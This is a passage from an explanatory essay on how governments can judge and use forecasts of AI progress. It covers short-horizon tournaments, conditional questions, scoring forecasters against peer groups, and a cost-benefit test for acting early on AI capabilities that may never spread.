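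Questions that take a long time to resolve also leave forecasters without a track record. Nobody has resolved a forecast of AGI, and skill on short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had failed.

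So the reply is only partly right. A live forecast is better than none, especially when the forecasters explain their reasons, but a minister can't tell from a 2035 median whether those forecasters are skilled. Several methods could provide that information sooner, or at least improve forecasters' incentives.

### Getting answers sooner

One option is to ask about uptake over a short period. AI Digest's revenue question resolved within a year, and in some fields uptake rises before the harm occurs. If a survey in July 2029 showed accounting firms handing whole sets of books to AI, the government in the earlier example could begin its two-year preparations then. The program would open in July 2031, after 30% of the job losses instead of 70%. In cybersecurity, officials similarly took the surge in software patches as a sign of change while attacks still looked normal. But uptake is only a proxy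 for job losses, since firms may adopt AI and keep their bookkeepers. The survey would therefore justify preparing a program more than opening it.

Sarma and colleagues recommend holding tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away and recording who forecasts them well. They cite an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, on forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. Experts and superforecasters both expected too little progress at first. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters still expected too little. Feedback from resolved questions seems to have helped only the researchers, which a decision-maker would want to know before relying on either group.

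AISI's measurements could supply such questions. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Task length would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one, so a one-year question could distinguish between them. But such questions test only forecasts about capability, and the AI Digest results showed that forecasters can be accurate about capability without being accurate about uptake.

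Conditional questions connect capability questions to impact questions. A forecaster could estimate how many AI-assisted attacks the NCSC will record in 2027 if an open model completes The Last Ones by March, and how many if none does. Sarma and colleagues would also like conditions about policy, because officials who know only that an event has a 20% chance can't tell whether they can change that chance. Only the forecast whose condition comes true can be scored, so half the answers remain untested. A conditional forecast also doesn't isolate the effect of the condition. Governments tend to pass strict rules when they expect trouble, so forecasters may reasonably predict more attacks under strict rules, even if the rules work.

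The last option is to score forecasters against other forecasters' answers. Each person predicts the median answer of a separate group with a good record, so organizers can pay out within weeks, even on a question about 2050. This rewards effort if thinking hard about the truth is the best way to guess what a careful group will say. It also rewards people for matching any mistake the group shares. If Steinhardt had scored people against superforecasters, those who expected too little progress would have won. The choice of group matters a great deal for the largest risks. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters and experts in one tournament still disagreed substantially about these risks after months of structured debate. The method can draw out considered answers, but it can't establish whether they are correct.

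All of these methods depend on frequent updates. Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, needed two updates that year.

### Acting on a capability that never spreads

A government that always responds to capability will avoid being late, but it will sometimes prepare for harm that never comes. The AI may prove too expensive or unreliable outside the laboratory, or attackers may find older methods easier. Sarma and colleagues list several drawbacks of acting too early. Compliance may favor large companies over start-ups, restrictions on open models may concentrate power in a few labs, and badly drawn rules may block tools that defenders need. Some research will not happen, and nobody can measure what it would have discovered.

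These costs are easy to neglect because they are spread thinly and appear late, while a catastrophe is vivid. Sarma and colleagues warn that the asymmetry argument, that being unprepared is worse than being overprepared, can justify almost any level of spending if people push it far enough.

A rough test is to compare the cost of preparing with the loss it would prevent. If early action costs K and would avoid a loss of B, it is worth taking when the probability of the harm, given the capability, is above K/B. Suppose setting up a retraining program early costs $1 billion and would prevent $4 billion in losses. The government should go ahead only if it thinks mass layoffs have more than a one-in-four chance of following the capability. For safeguards that cost $100 million and would prevent a $100 billion disaster, any chance above one in a thousand is enough. The test depends on an accurate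 estimate of K, which has to include hidden costs as well as the budget.

Governments can also prepare in stages. Technical staff, independent testing and better records of who is losing work are worth having under most forecasts, and Sarma and colleagues would fund this capacity regardless of timelines. More expensive or restrictive measures can wait for stronger evidence of spread, provided that they can still take effect before serious harm occurs.

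The same caution applies to Zero Energy. If a company reads about the December test and spends its whole security budget on defending against new kinds of attack, which may never reach it, its exposed old credentials will leave it open to the attacks the NCSC is already seeing.
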